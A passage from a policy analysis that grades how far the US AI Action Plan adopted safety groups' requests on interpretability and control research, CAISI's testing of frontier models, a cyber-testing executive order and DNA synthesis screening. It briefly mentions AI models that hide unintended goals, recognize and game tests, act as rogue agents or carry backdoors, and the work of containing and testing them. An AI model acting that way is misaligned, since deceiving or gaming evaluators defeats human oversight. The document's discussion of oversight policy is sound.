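Two organizations that later welcomed the plan's support for interpretability, control and robustness research had not asked for it in their submissions. Anthropic was one of them. None of the six headings in its submission concerns interpretability, and the word "interpretable" appears only in the company's description of its own work. Its request that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use their existing powers to accelerate AI research and procurement does not mention interpretability either. After the plan came out, the company commended the support for all three fields in *Thoughts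 on America's AI Action Plan* and called them "important lines of research that must be supported". It also wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its response to OSTP, which is a fair description of several other subjects but not of this research.

MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists research on interpretability and control among the proposals that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had shared with the administration, but none of the 26 recommendations in ARI's submission mentions either. The closest is its request for a well-funded AI Safety Institute to help the United States lead in reliability. ARI may have raised interpretability with officials separately, or it may count reliability as the same thing.

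### What the plan adopted

In the plan, the White House acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a language model produced a specific output. This makes a system's behavior hard to predict, so advanced AI is hard to use in defense, national security and other settings "where lives are at stake". According to the plan, research breakthroughs would let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains".

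Three actions follow:

- DARPA is to lead a technology development program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF.
- The next National AI R&D Strategic Plan is to give priority to fundamental advances in the same fields.
- Several departments, CAISI, NSF and academic partners are to organize a hackathon in which people from American universities test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities.

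None of the proposals described here called for a hackathon. It would find problems in existing systems, whereas the commenters mostly wanted money to develop methods that don't exist yet. The other two actions are close to specific requests:

| Source of the request | Request | Counterpart in the plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenters in IFP's analysis | Defense money for research on robustness and explainability | The DARPA program | Adopted |
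| Federation of American Scientists | Priority in the R&D Strategic Plan | The same action | Adopted |
| Federation of American Scientists | A consortium with AI companies and universities, using fast grants and prizes | DARPA, CAISI and NSF work together, with no mention of companies, grants or prizes | Weakened |
| Federation of American Scientists | An NSF fellowship | None | Absent |
| IFP | A "grand challenge" comparable to the Human Genome Project | A DARPA program of unstated size | Weakened |
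| IFP | Advance commitments to buy interpretability tools | None | Absent |
| Bau and colleagues | Sustained funding through DARPA, NSF and the Energy Department | A program without the Energy Department or any stated duration | Weakened |
| Bau and colleagues | Computing reserved for interpretability research | More computing and models for researchers in general | Weakened |
| Bau and colleagues | A NIST working group on interpretability standards | None | Absent |

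The first "adopted" rating is generous. The plan names the agency and the research that commenters wanted, but neither the plan nor IFP's description of the commenters' requests specifies a funding amount. Even a token program would therefore have matched the requests.

Readers disagreed about how much the passage promised. In its commentary on the plan, ARI described the passage as a call for "major investment". A commentary published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, called the recommendations modest given the risks, said the planned partnership lacked the necessary urgency and scale, and argued for a dedicated national effort. The text supports the AEI commentary's reading better, because although the heading includes the word "invest", the actions only direct agencies to launch, prioritize and coordinate.

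Under a separate heading, "Advance the Science of AI", the White House also wanted the R&D Strategic Plan to prioritize research into new approaches that "advance the capabilities of AI". Federal research money might therefore make models more powerful faster than it makes them understandable. The Action Plan doesn't specify how to divide the money between these two goals.

### What the military rationale kept and dropped

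A safety researcher could accept most of the White House's reasoning. Nobody fully understands AI systems, so their behavior is hard to predict, which is dangerous when lives depend on them. In the plan, this lack of understanding is an obstacle to using AI, and research is the way to remove it. But METR had warned OSTP that AI systems might acquire and hide goals their developers never intended. If so, the lack of understanding is a reason to be careful about building more powerful systems at all, and interpretability could help developers decide when to stop.

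The plan also doesn't make military use of AI conditional on the research. It urges the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI while ensuring that their use of it is secure and reliable. But it sets no standard for how well a system must be understood first, and it has no provision for slowing adoption if the research fails or takes a decade.

DARPA restored much of the safety argument when it expanded the plan's single bullet into a research agenda. Its guide defines control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This is broader than the usual meaning in AI safety, but the research problems include some that safety researchers would recognize. One is goal misgeneralization, in which a model that behaved well in training fails badly in a new situation. Another is how to contain an AI agent that may not be trustworthy because its learned goals may differ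 from what its operators want. DARPA also discusses an AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior" and notes that capable agents may recognize a test and game it.

DARPA argues that many current interpretability methods find only correlations: they show that a feature is associated with a decision, but not that it caused the decision. It wants methods that identify the mechanisms responsible and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. It also asks how to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, when investigators can't see inside the model. AI systems used to automate explanations could also produce fluent but wrong accounts of a model's behavior, leading people to trust the model too much.

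The military purpose still affects what counts as success. DARPA wants containment that does not reduce "mission effectiveness", and ways to correct or pause an agent without disrupting fast-moving operations. These requirements are reasonable for a weapon or an intelligence system, but effective safeguards often reduce speed or usefulness, and a program that treats this loss as a defect may leave out the strictest ones. DARPA acknowledges the trade-off and suggests, for example, requiring prior approval only for high-stakes actions.

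The plan's military rationale for this research narrowed its purpose more than its content, because a technique for detecting hidden goals works the same way whether a military officer or a safety researcher uses it. The plan includes no commitment to act on an alarming result.

### AI Forge and the money

DARPA developed its program, AI Forge, jointly with NSF and in collaboration with CAISI. The guide quotes the plan's bullet as the program's basis. At a DARPA workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies agreed on the problems to work on. DARPA announced the program on June 1, 2026, just over ten months after the plan's release.

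DARPA issued a request for information with the announcement, asking American universities for brief responses to help it design the program. Nearly 130 replied, according to the program's web page, *AI Forge*. The agency took this as proof of nationwide demand, though a short reply takes little effort and may lead to a grant.

The program pays for research projects led by universities, which DARPA calls Project Ventures. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition and negotiates the contracts, while a governing council chooses the winners. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that operates the program's website, gives the rules:

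- Each university could submit one proposal per cycle, on one research problem.
- A project in the first cycle could cost at most $1.5 million, including labor and overhead. Cloud computing was not part of the main cost estimate.
- Projects last 12 months, and new calls for proposals should come about every six months.
- Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, though other foreign researchers can take part with approval.
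- Researchers should release their results under permissive open-source licenses.

Some of these features resemble requests that the plan had weakened. AI Forge brings together government, companies and universities, as the Federation of American Scientists wanted, and its short projects are closer to fast grants than to traditional research funding. DARPA also promises university researchers access to frontier-scale computing and models, which would meet part of the request from Bau and colleagues. Northeastern University, where Bau works, is one of the listed participants. These similarities don't show that DARPA based its design on either proposal.

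The access may not be the kind that interpretability researchers need. GovSignals tells applicants to estimate the "compute or model credits" their projects require. Credits normally buy a model's answers, not access to its internal calculations. Unless the companies agree to provide more access, researchers who want to study those calculations may have to use models with public weights, which was the situation Bau and colleagues had complained about.

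The rules also prevent most of the organizations that lobbied for the research from leading a project. Only universities and military academies can lead one, so nonprofits and startups such as Transluce and Goodfire would have to join as a university's partners or subcontractors.

There is no public evidence that any AI Forge money had reached a researcher by late November 2026, sixteen months after the White House published the plan. In August, the GovSignals page listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. By late November, the website listed a second set of research problems (GovSignals, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*) but still no awards. Universities may have won unannounced contracts.

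Neither the program's web page nor the forum's website gives a total budget or NSF's contribution. DARPA has not announced how many projects it will fund, but as an illustration, twenty projects at the first-cycle limit would cost $30 million, excluding computing costs. That would be a significant sum for academic interpretability research but far less than the billions spent on the Human Genome Project.

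The second set of problems is at least as relevant to AI safety as the first. It adds a fourth area, assurance, which covers how to check scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise and how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. One problem in the control area is how to keep authority over AI that conducts research and experiments on its own. The website also gives CAISI a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

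The status of the plan's other two actions is less clear. OSTP asked the public in 2025 for comments on a new R&D Strategic Plan, but no published text had surfaced by December 2026, so it is not known what priority it would give interpretability or how that compares with capabilities research. In September 2025, OSTP and the White House budget office sent agencies a memo on research priorities for fiscal year 2027. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that AI and quantum computing were at the top. Such memos set priorities but do not provide funding, and "AI" covers far more than the three fields in the plan.

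The White House also did not present this research as one of its main goals. According to the Wilson Center, Kratsios's testimony to the House Science Committee in January 2026 reduced the plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

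## Government testing of frontier models

Governments need to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. Interpretability research may eventually explain why models behave as they do, but for now testing is the best way to find out what they can do. Several safety organizations and developers asked the administration to keep the federal office that does this testing and to expand its role. The plan adopted much of what they asked for. Since then, the office has lost two directors and stopped publishing its results, and another agency has taken the lead on part of its work.

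### What the testers need

A test of a dangerous capability usually gives the model a task that resembles part of a real attack. Testers might ask it to break into a simulated computer network or solve a problem that often stops people who try to make a chemical weapon. They can compare its answers with those of experts or earlier models. If the model succeeds, the testers have shown that it has the capability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the same model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools.

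Testers need access to the model, preferably before its release. The public version will often refuse a dangerous request, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have helped. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards to allow thorough testing. Early access matters most when a developer intends to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them afterward.

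Testers also have to know what would help an attacker. A model can give a long, accurate answer about nerve agents that contains nothing beyond a university textbook, and only someone who knows where real weapons programs get stuck can distinguish it from an answer that would help. Governments classify much of this knowledge.

Testers can't send classified questions to a company's ordinary servers, so they need secure computers powerful enough to run a frontier model. They also need colleagues who understand both AI and weapons or hacking, and who can get security clearances. Unless a law requires the developer to cooperate, testers need the developer to agree on what it will hand over, how the government will protect that material, and who will see the results.

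### What the commenters proposed

Anthropic covered nearly all of these needs in its submission. It wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful model quickly, American or foreign, for the advantages it might bring as well as the threats. It asked the administration to:

- preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the agreements the institute had signed with American developers
- direct NIST to develop national security evaluations and a protocol for systematically testing powerful models, in consultation with the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and others
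- ensure that the government had the classified computing it needed for thorough tests
- build a team with expertise in both national security and AI

Anthropic already had one of those agreements. The institute announced it in August 2024 along with one for OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Preserving the arrangement would therefore have added little burden for the company, and might have brought its competitors under similar scrutiny.

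Anthropic's best argument for government testing came from its own tests of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download. R1 answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the wording made the malicious purpose obvious. Anthropic did not think R1 knew enough to be a national security threat. But a later model with equally weak safeguards could know enough, and the government would need to find that out within days of the model's release. Anthropic wanted the government to build the capacity to do so before deciding whether to require tests by law.

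Americans for Responsible Innovation's first recommendation concerned the institute. The group wanted it to regularly assess how advances in AI were changing the risks, keep the White House informed, and evaluate foreign models such as R1 to measure how far ahead the United States was. The institute, an office several levels down in the Commerce Department, would have sent its findings directly to the National Security Council and OSTP. The group also wanted the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to work with the institute on identifying new AI capabilities that could endanger critical infrastructure.

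The Frontier Model Forum was more interested in the quality of the tests. It asked for investment in AI measurement, including research designs that other testers could replicate, and thought NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories were well placed to develop them. It proposed voluntary government tests, as well as testbeds at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons. It also wanted the government to work with foreign institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute. Developers that sell the same model in many countries have an interest in those countries agreeing on how to test it.

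The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggested refocusing the institute on export controls, but the institute's staff were not suited to that work. Enforcing chip controls depends on customs records, inspections and investigators, and people hired to test language models have no special advantage in any of these. The suggestion makes more sense as a way to save an unpopular office by giving it a job the administration cared about.

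### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Lutnick restructured the institute in June 2025, after the comment period closed and before the White House published the plan. The House Science Committee's briefing paper lists six tasks that Lutnick gave the renamed office, CAISI. It was to be the industry's main government contact for AI testing and research, and to make voluntary agreements with companies. It would conduct unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities and of risks in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, lead evaluations of American and adversary systems, and coordinate testing with other agencies. It would also work with NIST on AI guidelines and on ensuring American dominance of international AI standards.

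Under Biden, leading companies had also voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the old institute and follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Lutnick kept the testing and the voluntary agreements, dropped "safety" from the name, and placed much more emphasis on foreign competitors. The department's announcement called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title.

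Anthropic had asked the government to preserve the institute, and in substance it did. But Lutnick made that decision a month before the plan appeared. The plan refers to CAISI as an existing body in many of its actions, including several on cybersecurity that have little to do with testing frontier models.

### The plan's two passages on evaluation

The plan covers evaluation under two headings, in different pillars and for different reasons. Under "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem," in the innovation pillar, the White House describes evaluations as the AI industry's way of assessing performance and reliability, and says they could be especially useful in regulated industries. It suggests that regulators should, over time, "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI. A regulator could conceivably use a test result to decide whether a medical AI product meets an existing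 legal standard. The suggestion is the closest either passage comes to giving evaluations legal consequences, and it would affect particular uses of AI more than the development of frontier models.

Under the plan, NIST, including CAISI, is to publish guidelines that help federal agencies evaluate the AI systems they use. NIST, the Energy Department, NSF and other science agencies are to support research on measuring AI. CAISI is to hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers can share what they have learned about building evaluations. The Energy Department and NSF are to invest in testbeds, and the Commerce Department is to convene a consortium on new measurement techniques.

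In the other passage, which is in the diplomacy and security pillar, the White House warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also argues that because American models are the most capable, the risks found in them are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. This gives even an official who cares only about China a reason to test American models.

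Under the plan, CAISI is to lead evaluations of frontier systems in partnership with their developers, helped by agencies with expertise in weapons and cyber risks. It is also to assess adversaries' AI systems for security flaws, malign foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden features that let an attacker take control of a system or change its behavior. Agencies are to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions are to build national security evaluations and keep them up to date.

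| Source of the request | Request | Counterpart in the plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Preserve the institute and its work with developers | CAISI leads evaluations in partnership with developers | Adopted |
| Anthropic | Develop national security evaluations | The same action, with a duty to keep them up to date | Adopted |
| Anthropic | A protocol for systematic testing | Evaluations, with no protocol | Weakened |
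| Anthropic | Classified computing for evaluations | Classified computing for agencies' own AI work | Redirected |
| Anthropic | A team that combines AI and national security expertise | Priority for recruiting AI researchers at several agencies | Weakened |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Regular assessments of AI risk for the White House | Shared intelligence on foreign AI projects | Weakened |
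| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Evaluate foreign models to measure the US lead | The same action, plus foreign models' adoption and security flaws | Adopted |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Turn the institute toward export control enforcement | No role for CAISI in chip enforcement | Absent |
| Frontier Model Forum | Support for the science of AI measurement | The same action | Adopted |
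| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary government tests before and after release | Tests in partnership with developers, at no stated time | Adopted |
| Frontier Model Forum | Testbeds for national security | Testbeds for sectors such as farming, transport and health care | Redirected |
| Frontier Model Forum | Coordination with foreign testing institutes | None | Absent |

The missing protocol matters because it would settle in advance which models the government tests, at what stage, for which dangers, and what happens if the results are bad. Without one, CAISI has to negotiate these points with each company, and two developers with equally capable models may face different tests. It is less clear whether the plan provides classified computing for testing. CAISI might be able to use the machines that agencies acquire under the plan, but the White House wanted them for running AI on the government's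 own secrets and did not mention evaluations.

Both passages are also narrower than many safety researchers would like. METR had warned of models that hide malign goals, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had asked for research on tests for deception. Most of the dangers the White House lists for American frontier models involve a person using the model to do harm. It mentions possible "malicious behavior" by a model itself only when discussing adversaries' systems. The plan does not direct CAISI to test American models for deception, though CAISI could still do so, since "novel security vulnerabilities" is a flexible phrase.

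### Chinese censorship and other additions

The White House gave CAISI and NIST some work that none of the safety proposals described here had requested. CAISI is to study frontier models from China for censorship and "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", and to publish its evaluations as appropriate. NIST is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that use or build AI. NIST is also to measure how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as health care and agriculture.

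Testing for censorship isn't technically difficult. A tester can ask a Chinese model about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre in English and Chinese and compare the answers with those of other models. The results could help a foreign government choose a model for its schools. But they don't show whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and specialists who work on censorship tests have less time to test for that.

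This is also the only action in the plan that mentions publishing evaluations of particular models. For American models, the White House did not specify whether anyone outside the government and the developer would learn the results.

All testing under the plan is voluntary. A developer can decline to give CAISI a model, or provide it too late for the tests to affect the release. CAISI cannot delay a model that does badly. The plan does not require tests, which Anthropic had conditionally supported. The Frontier Model Forum had asked only for voluntary tests, which the plan adopted.

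### What the House heard, and what CAISI tested

The House Science Committee's research subcommittee held a hearing on the plan on January 14, 2026, with OSTP director Kratsios as the only witness. The committee's briefing paper cited specific funding for some recommendations: up to $100 million for remotely operated laboratories, and $75 million from NSF and $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia for open-source scientific models. It mentioned no new money for evaluations and no results from them, noting only that the recommendations on evaluations matched Lutnick's June announcement and a bill the committee had passed in 2024. According to the Wilson Center's summary of his testimony, Kratsios reduced the plan to three priorities, and testing was not among them.

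The bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have authorized a center similar to CAISI. It lapsed at the end of that Congress, so CAISI still had no statute of its own when the subcommittee met. A statute could set an agency's duties, require it to report to Congress and make it harder to close. Lutnick had renamed the institute and rewritten its tasks without asking Congress.

CAISI's clearest achievement was its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which it announced on May 5, 2026. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the plan. NIST did not mention Amazon or Meta, which belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when the Forum wrote to OSTP.

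The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. They also support testing in classified environments, although Lutnick's original instructions had mentioned only unclassified evaluations. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. In practice, the government had moved toward the classified testing Anthropic had asked for, even though the plan's own action on classified computing dealt with something else.

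NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that their developers had not released. The announcement doesn't identify the models, give a start date for the count, or describe any case in which a test led a developer to change or delay a product. The agreements are supposed to encourage "voluntary product improvements", but outsiders can't tell how often they do.

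CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, with its competitors. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, CAISI combined scores from nine widely used public tests of cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. It also used an internal test, PortBench, in which a model must translate command-line tools from one programming language to another.

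This kind of comparison is good for judging the American lead, as Americans for Responsible Innovation had wanted, but it is less informative about danger. A high score in mathematics is weak evidence of how useful a model would be to a terrorist, and private companies and universities can run public benchmarks themselves. Developers may also have trained their models on the answers, deliberately or not, which would inflate the scores. In July 2026, NIST took a step toward fixing this with the AI Technology Evaluation, a new platform that grades models in selected areas on data that only the platform has (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

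### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave other agencies the lead on testing AI's hacking abilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA, the government's main electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

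Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the models early to strengthen their defenses. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also bars using these provisions to create a mandatory license for new models.

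Anthropic had proposed that NIST develop the tests and consult the intelligence agencies. Trump's order instead has the security agencies lead on cyber capabilities and consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director. The order doesn't name CAISI, and it doesn't cover the chemical, biological and nuclear risks that the White House had also assigned to CAISI in the plan.

Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows more about offensive hacking than any civilian office and has the secure computers that CAISI lacked, but the drawback is secrecy. Later in June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight within the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the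 public should see.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Kratsios and the national cyber director about the reported pause in a letter dated June 26. He argued that more research from CAISI would help the companies that build models and the people who design tests for them (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd was making the case for transparency in the administration's own terms, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November.

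Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed report on which model is best at breaking into hospital networks would help criminals, and a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass, or to fail and so avoid the "covered" designation. But these concerns don't explain withholding the general procedure. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on August 3 that the administration had settled the details of the cyber tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official did not say what the government would measure or how it would report the results.

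The administration had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

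Mingyan Liu makes the most developed criticism of the new system in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. Their staff already work on classified projects and don't depend on AI developers for money. The security agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

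This would probably catch technical errors without exposing the tests. It would help less against political pressure, because these centers depend on government contracts, many of them with the Defense Department. Liu acknowledges that another layer of review would take time and money but considers this manageable, since the centers already have the staff and secure buildings.

### Leadership, money and independence

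In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, then almost immediately replaced Burns with Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. A department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still joining. The Associated Press later called this a firing.

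The Commerce Department confirmed to Axios on July 20 that Chris Fall had resigned as CAISI director after three months (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting director, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

The plan's call to recruit leading AI researchers has also received little funding. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the ABC News story. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year including overhead, for example, the whole allocation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Skilled AI researchers can earn far more than that at the companies whose models they would be testing. OpenAI is among those asking policymakers to give the center more money and support.

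The administration's autumn measures did not clearly strengthen CAISI. Officials renamed it again, adding "Super Intelligence" to the title. Leading developers signed the voluntary White House Accord in September, but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor their compliance, so it was unclear whether CAISI would have a role in monitoring. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

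Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Americans for Responsible Innovation had wanted the testers' findings to reach the White House, and some people thought the closer connection might bring CAISI more influence and funding. Critics feared that political appointees could soften or suppress findings inconvenient for the industry. That risk is greater now that CAISI has stopped publishing, because outsiders can no longer compare what its staff found with what the administration says about a model. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI, but pointed to the new task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from a council of science advisers.

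## Screening of synthetic DNA orders and other biosecurity measures

Someone who learned from an AI model how to make a biological weapon would still need the materials. Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order and are well placed to notice dangerous requests. Several organizations asked the administration to keep a Biden-era policy that encouraged this screening. The plan promised a stronger policy, and in November 2026 the White House issued rules that deliver much of it. The rules don't take full effect until October 2027 and cover only buyers who receive federal research money.

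### How screening works

A researcher who needs a particular stretch of DNA or RNA (nucleic acids) can send a company the sequence as text and receive the physical molecule, perhaps for work on a vaccine or a crop. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for ordering it. If something looks wrong, the company can ask questions, refuse the order and report it to the authorities.

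Some laboratories own benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on site. Manufacturers can check who buys these machines, and the machines can have controls on what they make.

*Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025), written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, described screening as one of the last lines of defense against someone who has already misused an AI model. Screening doesn't depend on the cooperation of AI developers, and it works the same way whether the customer learned from a chatbot or a textbook. It would be less reliable against a dangerous sequence that AI had designed from scratch and that current tools did not recognize, though it is uncertain how soon AI could produce one. NIST's research web page *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes an experiment with Microsoft and the DNA maker Twist Bioscience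 that used AI to redesign harmless proteins. The predicted structures of the new versions were similar to those of the originals, but the new proteins did not necessarily still work.

A company that screens DNA orders pays for the checks and loses the sales it refuses, but this does little for public safety if the customer can buy from another company. Emily Leproust, the chief executive of Twist, considers the vast majority of DNA companies responsible, but not all of them, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). Meeting that target could still leave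 almost a fifth of these companies without full screening.

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Researchers announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and a few years later private groups developed screening software for DNA companies (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier, though far too little to make a virus. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promised to screen orders. The government published screening guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023.

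### The 2024 Framework

On April 29, 2024, OSTP released a framework for screening nucleic acid synthesis orders, as Biden's executive order on AI had directed. OSTP's announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), presented the framework as a way to manage the risks of AI while benefiting from synthetic biology.

The Framework's main requirement was that recipients of federal funding for life sciences research buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop machines only from companies that followed it. According to a compliance guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), those companies had to screen customers and sequences, report potentially illegitimate orders, keep records, and protect their information from hackers.

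Agencies already attach conditions to their grants, so the government could use this method without a new law. Any company that wanted university customers had a reason to comply. But companies vouched for their own compliance ("self-attestation"), and a company with no federally funded customers could ignore the Framework.

The Framework's status was unclear when OSTP asked for comments on the AI plan. Trump had revoked the Biden order on which the Framework was originally based, but had not canceled the Framework itself. Several agencies had reportedly written it into their grant terms, with compliance due by April 26, 2025. The Johns Hopkins center ran an information website for buyers and suppliers, and many of them wrote to ask whether the Framework still applied. The center expected that the uncertainty had slowed company sign-ups.

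On May 5, nine days after the compliance deadline, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) states on its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies will revise or replace the Framework to comply with the order. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the order renewed the link to federal funding and added enforcement provisions, and the new version was due on August 1, 2025.

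### What the commenters proposed

The three organizations with the most detailed proposals all wrote in March, before Trump had committed to any screening policy. Their main request was modest because the Framework already existed and the leading companies supported screening.

The Johns Hopkins center asked the administration to "preserve and reaffirm" the Framework, extend the April deadline by a couple of months, and consider asking companies and researchers what guidance they needed. The Framework's stricter requirements for benchtop machines and shorter sequences were due in 2026, and the center worried that agencies would not adopt them without clear direction from the White House.

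Part of its case was the benefit to American business. Hopkins and colleagues wrote that the American DNA companies that had led on security also led the market, and that nearly all the firms selling screening services were based in the United States. A purchasing rule would therefore bring American companies more customers. The point about screening firms is the stronger one. Large DNA companies may screen because they can afford to, so their success doesn't show that screening helps sales.

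The center's other main proposal was that the AI Safety Institute develop tests of AI models for biological risk, and eventually a biosecurity standard. It wanted the institute to focus on abilities that could lead to a pandemic or another mass-casualty event. Nobody can test a model for every potentially harmful biological ability, and the government had not made clear to developers without their own biologists which ones mattered most. The center also asked for investment in biological data, computing, and training for people who understand both AI and biology.

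In Carter and Teran's *Public Comment*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, urged the government to strengthen the Framework, not just preserve it, and to commit to updating it every two years. NTI also wanted the United States to lead international work on screening, because companies make DNA in many countries and a weapon built abroad could still reach Americans. It added that common rules would keep American suppliers from having to compete with foreign ones that skip the checks.

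Carter and Teran also warned about AI models trained on biological data rather than mainly on text. These models can design molecules that do not exist in nature, and future versions might help someone design a pathogen worse than any in history. Screening only partly addresses this danger. NTI asked for research on safeguards for these models and for AI agents that work in laboratories, because methods for judging and limiting their risks were still underdeveloped.

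Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted to keep the Framework but change how companies check customers. It proposed risk-based checks, like those banks already use, with less paperwork for trusted laboratories and more attention to high-risk orders. This could make screening both cheaper and safer if companies can tell which customers to trust. The group also wanted the health department to consult the AI Safety Institute and regularly update its list of dangerous sequences as AI revealed new vulnerabilities. A separate proposal would have used government contracts to make AI developers prove that their models had safeguards against weapons of mass destruction.

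### What the plan adopted

Under the heading "Invest in Biosecurity", the White House warned that AI could give "malicious actors" new ways to make harmful pathogens. It called for several layers of screening, and recommended three actions:

- Require all institutions that receive federal funding for scientific research to use synthesis tools and providers with robust sequence screening and customer verification, and enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".
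- Have OSTP bring government and industry together to develop a way for providers to share data, so that they can screen for potentially fraudulent or malicious customers.
- Build and maintain national security evaluations of AI, an action repeated from the plan's heading on frontier models.

| Source of the request | Request | Counterpart in the plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins center | Preserve and reaffirm the Framework | Required use of screened providers, with enforcement | Adopted |
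| Johns Hopkins center | Extend the compliance deadline | None | Absent |
| Johns Hopkins center | Develop tests of AI models for biological risk | National security evaluations, including for biological weapons | Adopted |
| Johns Hopkins center | Put pandemic-scale dangers first and work toward a biosecurity standard | None | Absent |
| Johns Hopkins center | Train people in both AI and biology | Recruitment of AI researchers, with no mention of biology | Weakened |
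| NTI | Strengthen the Framework | Required use of screened providers, with enforcement | Adopted |
| NTI | Update the Framework every two years | None | Absent |
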